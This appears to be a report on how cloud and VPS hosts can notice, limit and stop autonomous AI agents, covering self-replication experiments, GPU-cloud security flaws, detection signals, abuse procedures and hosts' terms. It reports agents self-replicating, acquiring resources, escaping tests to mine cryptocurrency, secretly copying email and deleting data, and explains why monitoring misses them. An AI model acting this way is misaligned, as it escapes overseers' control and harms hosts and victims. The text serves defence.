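AISI stopped the evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic on 28 July. Control was easy to regain once somebody was looking, but the behaviour had started on 25 July and nobody was looking for those three days. AISI's staff had security monitoring and could inspect everything the agents did, two advantages that the owner of a $12 server usually lacks.

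The models and settings in those runs were not commercially available, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It does not expect the problem to go away with newer models. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Could an agent pay its own way?

METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, described the broader danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI companies have since given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules, while the measured ability of AI systems to do it has risen. Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger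 stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

The cost of servers is one reason to doubt that an agent could keep running. Air and colleagues put the price of the single GPU that ran Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. The two GPUs that ran the 122-billion-parameter model cost $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 a month. An agent would have to earn that much to cover its own costs, and twice as much to support one copy. It would struggle to do so through honest work, because anyone with a bank account and a legal name could rent the same hardware, download the same model and offer the same service more easily. An agent that rents its model pays only a few dollars for its server, but it also has to pay the model provider.

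Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could earn such sums. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, described by researchers linked with Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining rarely earns enough to cover the price of a rented server, but it can be profitable when someone else pays for the machine.

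An agent could therefore more plausibly support itself by theft than by earning money. In one day, the thieves in the earlier $14,000 case ran up a bill for the agency that would have covered more than two months' rent on a GPU server. But the agency noticed when its card was charged, and an agent relying on stolen accounts would have to keep finding new ones as their owners cancelled them.

Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade called this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of weakly defended machines. If every copy ran the 122-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, as in the experiment, the copies would need 26,000 GPUs, which would cost at least $65,000 an hour to rent.

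The objection from cost may not hold if a person pays for the servers. Air and colleagues consider criminals and state-backed groups who might release a self-replicating agent on purpose, much as they release ordinary malware now. Such an agent would not need to make a profit or open its own first account. Its creators might then lose control of it or not want to stop it. A persistent agent seems more likely to originate this way than by starting on its own, and the host would have a human customer for the first server.

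### Companies that rent out GPUs

"Neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI work, have the most to lose from an agent that carries its own model. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence, warned on X that these companies have limited cybersecurity. He wrote that the next time agents successfully go rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more ...". According to Asianet Newsable, which quoted the post, he also called on the companies to strengthen their defences greatly and on firms with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

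An agent taking over a host would be worse than one taking over a single customer's server. The host can suspend a customer's server, but an agent that controls the host's own management system may be able to block the suspension, hide its copies from staff or start new ones without being billed. The data centre could still cut the power, but that would also stop every other customer's work.

Sutskever's post offered no evidence, but some had appeared shortly before it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 30 August, reports the results of four months of testing on 32 GPU clusters from 25 companies. The testers found several failures to keep customers apart. On some services they could see information about other customers' systems, and on some they broke out of a container and gained full control of the machine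 running it. One provider was running software more than two years out of date, and in an afternoon the testers built a way for one of its customers to run commands inside another customer's environment. They demonstrated this on a second account of their own.

The testers relied on weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years, so an agent would not have needed to discover anything new to get the same results. The testers used AI models, though the leading commercial ones often refused to help, and wrote much of the code by hand or with open-weight models. But they were people with years of experience of these systems, and they started as legitimate customers with a cluster from the providers. An agent would first have to rent a machine or hijack one. It would then have to keep a large model running on GPUs whose owner may notice that they are busy. One badly configured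 dashboard would have made that easier, because it showed how heavily other customers were using their GPUs, and many were idle.

SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds, so it has some interest in showing that they differ in quality. But its findings are hard to dismiss, because it told the companies how to reproduce them and either checked each repair or received written confirmation of it. Nanos and colleagues are also sceptical of the more dramatic claims about AI and hacking. They looked for a surge in reported weaknesses in five widely used programs, including Nvidia's GPU driver and Docker, and found none.

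Weak security at a GPU cloud can also expose agents on ordinary virtual servers to attack. The testers could have attacked one customer that runs open-weight models for the public and sells access through the relay service OpenRouter. An intruder there could read the requests and possibly alter the replies. If the intruder inserted commands into those replies, an OpenClaw agent whose owner has switched off the approval prompts would carry them out on its own VPS, and its host would see only normal traffic to a well-known service.

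## What can a host notice, and how can it stop an agent?

A host can cut off any of its servers within seconds, so stopping an agent is easy once the host knows which server to stop. Noticing the problem is harder, because on an unmanaged VPS the host has plenty of measurements but little idea what they mean. By the time somebody complains, the agent may have done its damage or copied itself elsewhere.

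### What a host sees from outside

A host needs some information about every server to run its network and bill customers. Its routers can keep flow records, which list the addresses at both ends of each connection, the port numbers (a rough guide to the kind of service), the time and the amount of data. Flow records don't include the content. The hypervisor measures how much each server uses the processor and disk. The management interface, through which customers create and delete servers, can log every request and the key that authorised it.

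| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to thousands of addresses on one port, mostly without a reply | Search for machines to attack | Research survey, or a security company testing its clients |
| Many connections to other companies' mail servers | Spam | Newsletter or order confirmations |
| Large transfer to a new address | Stolen data, or a model's files on their way to another machine | Backup, or a move to another host |
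| Processor or GPU busy day and night | Cryptocurrency mining, or an agent running its own model | Video conversion |
| Burst of orders or deletions through the management interface | Stolen key or runaway agent | Software test, or a shop preparing for a sale |
| Steady traffic to a model provider | Unsupervised agent | Chatbot on a website |

Monitoring network traffic sometimes catches agents. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that AISI's staff stopped its July tests after detecting unusual data transfers. But AISI had set up those machines itself and knew what their traffic should look like. A host with thousands of customers doesn't know what each one's traffic should look like, and the same transfer from a customer's VPS could be a nightly backup.

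Encryption normally hides the model's instructions to the agent from the host, and a relay such as OpenRouter also hides which model provider the server is using. If the customer is a reseller, the host may see one account with hundreds of servers and no sign of who uses each one.

Some misbehaviour produces no outside signal. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them. If this had happened on a rented server, the host could have noticed only a few kilobytes written to disk.

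A managed agent host can see much more because it administers the operating system and the agent software. Without reading any conversations, it can check whether someone has turned off the approval prompts, which add-ons the agent uses and how many commands it runs in an hour. It can also stop the agent without shutting down the rest of the server.

### Confidential computing

A host could copy an ordinary VPS's memory through the hypervisor to learn more. Confidential computing largely removes that option. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the key from the hypervisor, so customers don't have to trust the host with their data. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard confidential machines still leave GPU memory and data on its way in or out exposed to the hypervisor. The paper's research system, Omega, adds GPUs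 with similar protection.

An agent that ran its own model on such a machine could hide the model, its instructions and its reasoning from the host. But the host would still carry the machine's traffic, so it would keep its flow records, and it could switch the machine off. Bodea and colleagues state that Omega does not defend against denial of service, which would include the host shutting the machine down.

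Omega can also supervise agents that the host cannot inspect. It runs them at the lowest of three privilege levels inside the protected machine. A program at a higher level checks each tool request and message against a policy before letting it through, and records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. However, users and agent developers write the policies, and the log goes to the user. A host would benefit only if its contract required customers to run such a system and hand over the log after a complaint. The hardware can produce a signed statement of which software is running, so the host could at least check for the supervising program.

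### Why an agent looks like ordinary automation

People have run unattended programs on servers for decades. Like a script that checks prices or backs up a database, an OpenClaw agent wakes on a timer, contacts a few outside services and goes idle again. Agents may issue commands faster than people do. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that the security company BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested over four weeks in response to some 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt. But an infrastructure host cannot count commands that run inside the server, and an ordinary script can also issue thousands.

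Harmful and harmless actions can also look identical to a host. If an agent sends a file to the wrong person, the flow record looks the same as if the recipient were correct. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If the agent places one anyway, the order is unauthorised only because of the operator's instructions.

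Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified the same gap. Ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may miss an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted records of the agent's reasoning, which the operator or the model provider might have but an infrastructure host would not.

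### How often would an alert be right?

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because harmful servers are rare. In a made-up example, a host has 100,000 servers, 50 of which are causing harm. If its detector catches 90% of the harmful servers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 45 harmful servers and about 1,000 harmless ones.

The detector then finds 45 of the 50 harmful servers. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 harmless ones, or about 1,000, so about 4% of the roughly 1,045 alerts are correct.

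If the host suspended every flagged server automatically, it would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers to stop 45 harmful servers. If staff spent ten minutes checking each alert before suspending a server, the work would take 174 hours, or more than four weeks for one person. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 harmless servers.

Alerts would be more reliable if they required a server to fail two tests. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 40 harmful servers and 10 harmless ones would fail both, so 80% of the remaining alerts would be correct. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because the same unusual customers tend to trigger several tests. For example, a security researcher who scans the internet may also order servers in bursts and move large files.

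Automatic suspension therefore makes sense only for signals that innocent customers almost never produce, such as a server flooding one target with traffic at full speed. Decoys might provide another such signal. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced agents. They suggest planting "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agencies' term.) A host could similarly set up fake login pages on unused addresses in its own network, though researchers' scans would reach those too.

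For weaker signals, the host can slow the server's connections, block one port or ask the customer for an explanation, so that an innocent customer loses some speed rather than a whole website. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend more of their systems than necessary if they cannot tell how far an AI incident extends.

### From an abuse complaint to suspension

An abuse complaint is stronger evidence than most automatic alerts, because somebody outside the host has already seen harm. The victim usually finds an IP address in its logs and looks up the abuse contact in the public address registry. MITRE's *Domain Registration Takedown* describes the equivalent process for domain names and advises complainants to include evidence that the customer broke the provider's terms. For a server, useful evidence includes the address, the relevant log lines and the exact time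 with its time zone, because hosts reuse addresses and a different customer may have had that one a day earlier.

The host matches the address and time to an account. If the account belongs to a reseller, the host can forward the complaint, which adds delay, or act on the server directly. Guidance on the community site of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, recommends that abuse contacts be available around the clock and that staff handle urgent suspension requests within hours. This guidance concerns domains, but if a host reads complaints only in office hours, an agent could keep running all weekend.

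Staff then check the complaint against the host's own records, partly because a competitor could send a false complaint. If the flow records show the server contacting the victim at the stated time, the host has good reason to act, whether or not an agent was responsible. The host can investigate later whether the agent acted uninstructed or on an attacker's hidden commands. The US agencies draw this distinction, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

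Next, the host contacts the customer, usually by email or support ticket, and sets a deadline. A few days may be reasonable for a badly configured program that sends a little spam. During an attack, the host should suspend the server first and explain afterwards. It helps to call or text as well as email, since the agent may be managing its operator's inbox. Saul (2026), who heads Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, recommends deciding beforehand which systems an organisation can isolate without breaking production, and considering the consequences of doing nothing. A host that has asked its larger customers about this in advance can isolate an agent's server without taking down the customer's website.

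#### Keeping the evidence

Switching off a server erases its memory, which may contain the agent's current conversation and keys, so the host should disconnect the network first, copy the memory and disk, and only then stop the machine. On a confidential machine, the copy of the memory would be unreadable. The host should also save its flow records and management-interface logs, because anyone with root can alter the logs on the server but not the ones the host keeps elsewhere. Investigators can't rely on rerunning the agent to see what it did, because a model may respond differently to the same input.

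Hosts may need to keep these logs for months. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company lists three delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach. A host that deleted logs after 30 days would have lost the relevant ones in all three cases, and a host that deleted them after 90 days would have lost them in the Google case.

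#### Telling the model provider

The host should tell the model provider as soon as its own records support the complaint and show that the server was using that provider. Waiting for the customer's deadline to pass would give other copies of the agent more time to act. The host cannot see the API key, because the connection is encrypted, but it can send the server's address and the relevant times. It does not need to send any of the customer's files. The provider can match the address and times with its own logs, disable the key and preserve the record of the agent's requests. This works less well if the agent reaches the provider through a relay, because the relay would first have to work out which requests came from that server.

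The customer also has to replace any keys that were on the server. In October, the company behind OpenCode, a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for model providers had leaked. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night, according to Lebanon24. Only the company that issued a key can revoke it, and the account holder may not know about the leak. If the host suspends a hijacked server without mentioning the keys, the thief can keep using them elsewhere.

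Before reconnecting the server, the host can ask the customer to confirm that the keys are new and the machine is clean. The US agencies recommend a fuller check before restarting an agent, covering its monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism. Their advice is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents.

### Speed and copies

The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). That is about 160 an hour. If a host had received a complaint halfway through and given its customer 24 hours to reply, the agents could have taken about 3,900 more actions at that rate.

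The delay matters more when an agent can copy itself. In the replication experiment by Air and colleagues, the agent took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread from one server to three others. If a host had suspended the first server after three hours, which is quick by ordinary standards, the agent would already have had three other copies, at least two of them with other companies. Someone would have to complain to each of those companies separately.

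The first host could still help find the copies. Its flow records might show a transfer of many gigabytes to an address at another company, and it could warn that company. An agent that rents its model is harder to trace this way because its files are small.

Suspending one server may not stop an agent, even at a single host. DigitalOcean publishes a command that sends one request to its management interface to create a new server with OpenClaw installed. An agent with the necessary access token could create another server while staff were suspending the first. The host should also freeze the account's access tokens, then search its logs for servers created since the incident began.

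### Limits that work in advance

Complaints are slow, so hosts also need limits that take effect before anyone notices a problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's affordances, the resources and opportunities around it, from its permissions, the authority it has to use them. A host largely determines the affordances on its own service, and the customer grants the permissions, but only from the options the host provides.

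#### Mail ports and traffic limits

Many hosts block port 25, which mail servers use to deliver messages to one another, until a customer asks them to open it. While the port is blocked, an agent on the server cannot deliver spam directly. It can still use an outside mail service over an encrypted web connection, but that service has its own limits and abuse staff. Few customers run a mail server, so the block causes little inconvenience.

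A limit on data per second would slow an agent that copies its own model to another server. The 13.5 GB of compressed parameters in Qwen3.6-27B would take less than two minutes to copy at 1 gigabit per second, 18 minutes at 100 megabits and three hours at 10 megabits. The lowest limit would also make ordinary backups very slow. These limits would barely affect a scan, which sends tiny messages to many addresses, so hosts also need to limit new connections per minute. Customers with a good reason to open many connections, such as search engines, could ask for an exemption.

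#### Spending and server caps

The DN42 agent's $6,531.30 bill comes to $272 an hour if spread evenly over 24 hours. At that rate, the agent would have spent $100 in about 22 minutes, but an alert set at $100 might not have reached the operator until the next day, because Amazon's billing data can be that late. A cap on what the account may create does not depend on billing data. Each order specifies the server's size, so Amazon can refuse it before there is any charge. A limit of eight virtual processors per server would have blocked the 48-processor machines that the agent chose.

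The even rate is a simplification, since the agent duplicated its setup as it went along. Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, also notes that the figures are based on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. But the conclusion would hold even at a tenth of that rate, because the agent would still have spent $100 in less than four hours.

A cap on servers does not limit every cost. Some of the DN42 bill may have come from traffic charges, which can keep growing on servers that the cap allows. The thieves who ran up $14,000 in a day through Amazon's model service ordered no servers. At a steady rate, they would have passed $100 in about ten minutes. A host that sells access to models needs a separate cap on requests or tokens, which it can count as they arrive.

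*AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) describes surprise bills as one of the most common problems for startups that use Amazon's cloud. Its tool scans an account for missing budget alerts, among other things, but new alerts would still depend on data that arrives late. Hard caps are more reliable, although a cap that stops a runaway agent can also stop an online shop from adding servers on its busiest day. A host could start every account with a low cap and require confirmation by phone to raise it, so that an agent with only the account's key could not raise its own limit.

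#### Narrow keys and delayed deletion

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom named excessive access as one of the five main categories of risk from agents, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. A narrowly scoped key might let an agent restart one server but not delete it or order another. If the host offers only full-access keys, even a careful customer has to give the agent too much power. Hosts can also issue keys that expire sooner. If the DN42 agent's key had expired after an hour, the agent could not have kept duplicating its setup, though any servers already running would have kept costing money.

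With delayed deletion, the host makes data unavailable at once but erases it only after a waiting period, such as seven days. This would have let PocketOS recover the database and backups that its agent deleted at Railway, provided the agent's key could not also cancel the waiting period. The delay would also preserve evidence if an agent or intruder deleted a server after an attack. Customers who must erase personal data quickly would need a faster option, and a person should have to confirm each use.

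#### Secure defaults

DigitalOcean's OpenClaw image has secure defaults that make the agent harder to hijack and protect the server from the agent. During setup, the image creates a random access token so that strangers can't control the agent. Its firewall limits how quickly outsiders can connect, and the agent ignores private messages from people the owner has not approved. The agent also runs inside a container.

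The block on commands and outgoing connections is the main protection for people other than the customer, and DigitalOcean tells customers how to turn it off. DigitalOcean calls this safe on a server used only for OpenClaw, because the agent still can't change system files or gain root access. That is reasonable for the server itself, but an agent can scan a network or harass someone by email without root access.

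An allowlist would be a compromise between blocking all outgoing connections and allowing every one. The US agencies recommend that organisations testing advanced agents limit network access to approved destinations and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. A host could supply an image whose allowlist contains only the model provider, the customer's messaging service and the sources of software updates, and the customer could add other sites. An allowlist would suit an agent that manages a calendar much better than one that researches the open web.

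If the list were stored on the server, anyone with root access could remove it. The host could instead enforce it in its own network, where changing it would require access to the customer's hosting account. On a managed service that doesn't give customers root access, the host could keep the list in place and review requests to extend it.

### Warning levels and exercises

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tries to define when incidents with AI agents should cause wider alarm. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of an unintended goal learned in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. A host's records would mainly show the acquisition of resources, such as unusual orders or the use of someone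 else's key. Self-preservation might appear as the agent moving to another server. Most of the others would be visible only in the agent's messages or reasoning.

The scale starts at Level 0, with no warning signs. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several incidents, and Level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm. At Level 5, people can no longer correct the system, and it causes large-scale harm.

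In August 2026, IST assigned Level 2 to the attack on Hugging Face, the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests and three intrusions by Claude models during Anthropic's evaluations. That seems low by IST's own criteria, because the description of Level 3 includes two or more warning signs in the same system and IST identified three in AISI's most serious case. In all the incidents, IST also found disabled safety filters, no live monitoring and a route to the internet. A host provides the route to the internet and could do some of the monitoring.

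The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran two exercises in 2025 about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. In the April exercise, participants had to respond to uncertain intelligence while the scenario added foreign interference and infrastructure weaknesses. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) names the CIA, the State Department and China among the roles, but no infrastructure company. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

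The February report addresses AI developers, the organisations that deploy their systems, and policymakers. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) added that the incidents potentially deserved the attention of "the internet ecosystem as a whole", but it did not assign hosts a specific task. IST's *Building Public-Private Trust* (2020) describes its earlier work with technology companies in exercises on denial-of-service attacks. A similar exercise for hosts could place copies of one agent with two companies and a reseller, send a complaint to only one of them, and measure how long they and the model provider take to stop every copy.

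## What rules have hosts adopted for AI agents?

Companies that install and maintain AI agents have begun to write contract terms covering the agents. Most of these companies make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does, and several require a person to supervise it. Companies that rent out only the machine mostly rely on older rules against hacking, scanning and spam, which apply to agents as they do to any other program.

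### Terms that name AI or agents

Cloudways (2026), a managed agent host whose customers contract with DigitalOcean, has some of the most detailed terms. It offers OpenClaw and a similar program called Hermes. Its terms of 13 October make the customer "solely responsible for your agent's behavior", even when the agent acts without a prompt. The customer must pay the model provider for any "runaway workflows" and provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This oversight includes giving clear instructions, granting only the permissions the agent needs and reviewing what it does and sends. For example, someone whose agent answers customers' emails would have to read at least some of the replies, and should not give the agent a key that can delete servers.

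Cloudways also supplies templates, files of standing instructions for the agent. It warns that any limits in them "are not technical controls" and that the agent might not follow them. The warning is useful because a customer might otherwise rely on an instruction such as "never delete a server" to prevent deletions. A customer who connects the agent to Cloudways' own management tools authorises everything the agent can do there, including deleting servers. A Cloudways customer in PocketOS's position would have agreed in advance to bear the loss.

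OneClickClaw, a one-owner business in Greece, sets up OpenClaw on servers from the Danish host Webdock. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) requires "meaningful human oversight", especially for actions with significant consequences, such as payments. Under the policy, customers should not let an agent make high-risk decisions without human review. They must act immediately if they learn that it is doing harm, and "The AI did it" is not a defence. The policy also bans "automated outreach" through an agent, which would rule out a common use in sales.

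Hosting.com's *Acceptable Usage Policy* (2026), updated on 1 May, requires customers to ensure "appropriate human oversight and review" of AI outputs and actions, particularly where these may affect other people. It also requires independent verification for medical, legal, financial or safety-related work that could do significant harm. A small firm whose agent drafts financial advice would therefore need someone to check the drafts against another source before a client sees them.

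Agento's *Terms of Service* (2026) require customers to monitor their agents and treat an agent's violation as the customer's own. The penalty for abuse is immediate termination without notice, refund or appeal. A customer could therefore lose the account because an intruder hijacked the agent and used it to send spam.

Some companies in this market require much less of customers. OpenClawInstall.AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) contains no duty of oversight, although the company sells managed OpenClaw hosting. Customers must protect their API keys and follow their model providers' rules, but an ordinary web host could otherwise use the same policy. By contrast, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) of FifthBoston.Services, a little-known provider, already applied to customers "deploying Autonomous Agents on our network" in December 2025, about a month after OpenClaw's first code appeared.

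### Large infrastructure hosts

AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) lists six prohibitions and doesn't mention AI. The policy was still dated 1 July 2021 when ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, captured the page on 21 October 2026. Breaking into a computer or sending spam would violate the policy whether an agent or a person did it.

Amazon's separate customer agreement, updated in June (AWS, 2026), makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless Amazon's own breach caused it. Under those terms, the DN42 agent's operator owed the full bill, and so did the agency whose keys were stolen. Amazon reportedly reduced the DN42 bill, apparently as a concession.

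Amazon does mention AI agents in its terms for particular products. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) summarises a new section of those terms on AgentCore Payments, a tool that lets agents pay sellers. Under that section, developers who use the tool accept full liability for transactions and disputes.

Google Cloud's policy still has no rule about agents, although an archived text (Google Cloud, 2026) shows that Google has revised the policy since 9 February. The policy bans unauthorised access only to Google's own services and equipment. If an agent broke into another company's server, Google would have to rely on its broader rules against illegal activity and violating other people's rights.

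Akamai's acceptable use policy, which took effect on 1 August, doesn't mention agents either (Akamai, 2026). However, when Akamai and Amazon decide whether a customer has violated their policies, both may consider what the customer does to prevent and detect prohibited activity. This is the closest either company comes to asking for oversight in its acceptable use policy. An operator who keeps logs and can show how they would stop the agent has a better case after an incident.

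An April 2024 version of Microsoft's policy banned intrusion, spam and malware, along with attempts to evade "metaprompts", the standing instructions that steer a model. Microsoft's terms also require Azure customers to ensure that their end users comply with the policy. The company had stricter rules for its own model service, and a November 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required "meaningful human oversight". In June 2026, Microsoft extended its code of conduct to every model that customers deploy through its Foundry platform, including other companies' models, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. But that code does not seem to apply to a customer who rents an ordinary Microsoft server and connects OpenClaw to an outside model provider, because that customer does not use Foundry.

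DigitalOcean has gone further than the other large infrastructure hosts. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated on 20 March, has a section on AI and automated systems that prohibits customers from letting AI make fully automated decisions about people in areas such as employment, credit, housing or healthcare without appropriate human oversight. The section does not require oversight for agents that scan networks or send email, but the older rules on scanning and spam still apply to them.

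Vercel, which hosts web applications, told customers it had changed its terms to clarify "shared responsibility" when AI acts on their accounts. The change covers Vercel's own AI and any outside tool the customer has connected. The deletion at Railway involved an outside tool of this kind.

#### Different rules on scanning

The older rules differ in what they forbid. Hetzner's *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* prohibits only three actions: scanning other people's networks, mining cryptocurrency, and using fake source addresses. DigitalOcean forbids scans without permission, while Amazon's acceptable use policy doesn't mention scanning. The scan that the DN42 agent planned would clearly have broken Hetzner's rule, but at Amazon somebody would have had to argue that it violated the network's security or availability.

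### Monitoring and enforcement

Smaller infrastructure hosts often have more specific procedures. Advin Servers (2026) gives customers 24 hours to answer an abuse complaint and suspends the server if they don't reply. The deadline applies to every kind of server, but it is also a crude test of whether customers supervise their agents, because an owner who ignores an agent all weekend will miss it. Advin says its agreement with the companies that lend it internet addresses requires it to act within a certain time.

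EDIS Global's *Prohibited applications and activities* allows the company to block outgoing mail on port 25 after one substantiated spam complaint. The block covers every address on the VPS and can last indefinitely if the customer does not resolve the problem satisfactorily. This is much milder than suspension because the agent can still do everything else.

Hoody rents out computers for agents and relays requests to model providers (Hoody, 2026). It does not proactively monitor customers' content, but it automatically checks for network signals such as mass scanning. It normally contacts the customer and sets a deadline, though it may suspend a server immediately during an attack. Hoody promises to take the smallest action that would work, starting by slowing connections or blocking particular destinations. It can also cut off access to its model gateway, which would disable an agent that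 depends on the gateway but leave the customer's website online.

Two of Hoody's rules would affect a self-replicating agent. Customers may not use AI agents to create accounts at scale. They also may not keep a processor at or near 100% around the clock for any purpose. An agent that constantly ran its own model on the server's processor could therefore break this rule without harming anyone. Hoody revises its terms often. The version that took effect on 26 November replaced one that was five days old.

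OneClickClaw monitors its servers much more closely. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) allow it to log the commands that customers type over a remote connection, record running processes and open ports, and look for scanning. Its administrators can inspect the agent's workspace files when they investigate an alert. A section of the same document, adapted from Webdock's terms, seems to contradict this: "We do not routinely monitor or surveil what you use your server for."

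OneClickClaw's policy has four steps: a warning, a limit on resources, suspension with the data preserved, and termination with deletion after 30 days. The company's terms, however, say it may terminate the account and delete the data if the customer does not appeal a suspension within seven days. An owner who checks the agent every two weeks could miss the entire appeal period.

Cloudways does not monitor the data that passes through an agent. It may immediately suspend an agent that poses "an active security risk to the Cloudways platform", but this wording does not cover risks to anyone else. If an agent attacked a stranger's server, Cloudways could instead use its right to disable features over misuse, or enforce DigitalOcean's policy, which also binds Cloudways customers.

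The table compares the terms. A dash means that the text has no specific rule on the point.

| Host | Type | Date of text | Who answers for the agent | Human oversight | Bans specific to AI or agents | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudways | Managed agent host | 13 Oct 2026 | Customer | Suited to task and consequences | – | None of agent's data | Immediate suspension for risk to platform |
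| OneClickClaw | Managed agent host | 3 May 2026 | Customer | "Meaningful" | Unreviewed high-risk decisions; automated outreach | Commands, processes, ports, traffic | Four steps; faster for severe cases |
| Agento | Managed agent host | 1 Feb 2026 | Customer | Must monitor agent | – | – | Immediate termination, no appeal |
| OpenClawInstall.AI | Managed agent host | 15 Feb 2026 | Customer, for API keys | – | – | – | Suspension, possibly without notice |
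| Hosting.com | Both | 1 May 2026 | Customer | "Appropriate", for AI services | Deceptive impersonation; excessive AI-driven load | Resource use | Suspension, possibly without notice |
| Hoody | Infrastructure host with model gateway | 26 Nov 2026 | Customer | Review and supervise | Creating accounts at scale | Network signals | Smallest effective action |
| DigitalOcean | Infrastructure host | 20 Mar 2026 | Customer | Only for sensitive decisions about people | Such decisions without oversight | May investigate | Suspension even for unintended violations |
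| AWS | Infrastructure host | 1 Jul 2021; agreement 1 Jun 2026 | Customer | – | – | May investigate | Immediate suspension on notice |
| Google Cloud | Infrastructure host | After 9 Feb 2026 | Customer, including end users | – | – | – | Suspension or termination |
| Akamai | Infrastructure host | 1 Aug 2026 | Customer, including its users | Considers customer's own processes | – | – | Blocking or suspension |
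| Hetzner | Infrastructure host | Undated | – | – | – | – | – |
| Advin Servers | Infrastructure host | 22 Aug 2026 | Customer | Resellers must monitor customers | – | Suspicious activity | Suspension after 24 hours without reply |
| EDIS Global | Infrastructure host | 10 Nov 2026 | – | – | – | – | Mail block after one spam complaint |

### Do the AI rules cover software that the customer installs?

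Hosting.com's duty of oversight applies where its services "include or enable the use of" AI. That clearly covers its server with OpenClaw already running. It is less clear whether it covers an ordinary unmanaged VPS on which the customer installs OpenClaw. In one sense, any server enables the use of AI. But Hosting.com's *Terms of Service*, which take priority if the documents conflict, describe AI services as something that certain Hosting.com services may include, and list "AI Application Hosting" separately from unmanaged VPS hosting. The customer could reasonably argue that the duty covers only Hosting.com's own AI products.

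A customer who won that argument would still gain little freedom, because Hosting.com bans port scanning and malware on all its services. Its ban on excessive load also mentions "AI-driven processes" but does not specify whose.

DigitalOcean's rules cover AI "made available through or operated using" its services, and "operated using" includes an agent that a customer installs. Its ban on attempts to "bypass, disable, or undermine safety mechanisms" in AI systems is harder to interpret, because its own setup guide tells customers to turn off the prompts that ask a person to approve commands. The ban is presumably aimed at people who try to make a model break its rules, but DigitalOcean could make this clear by naming the settings that customers may change.

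Some old rules would also be unreasonable if a host applied them strictly to an agent. DigitalOcean bans connections to networks "unless you have permission to communicate with them". An agent researching hotels might contact a hundred websites in an afternoon without asking any of them for permission.

Hoody has one clause for agents that act through its model gateway and another that requires customers to supervise any agent they use through its services. If an agent uses an outside model provider, the first clause would not apply, but the second probably would.

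### Can a host check for "meaningful oversight"?

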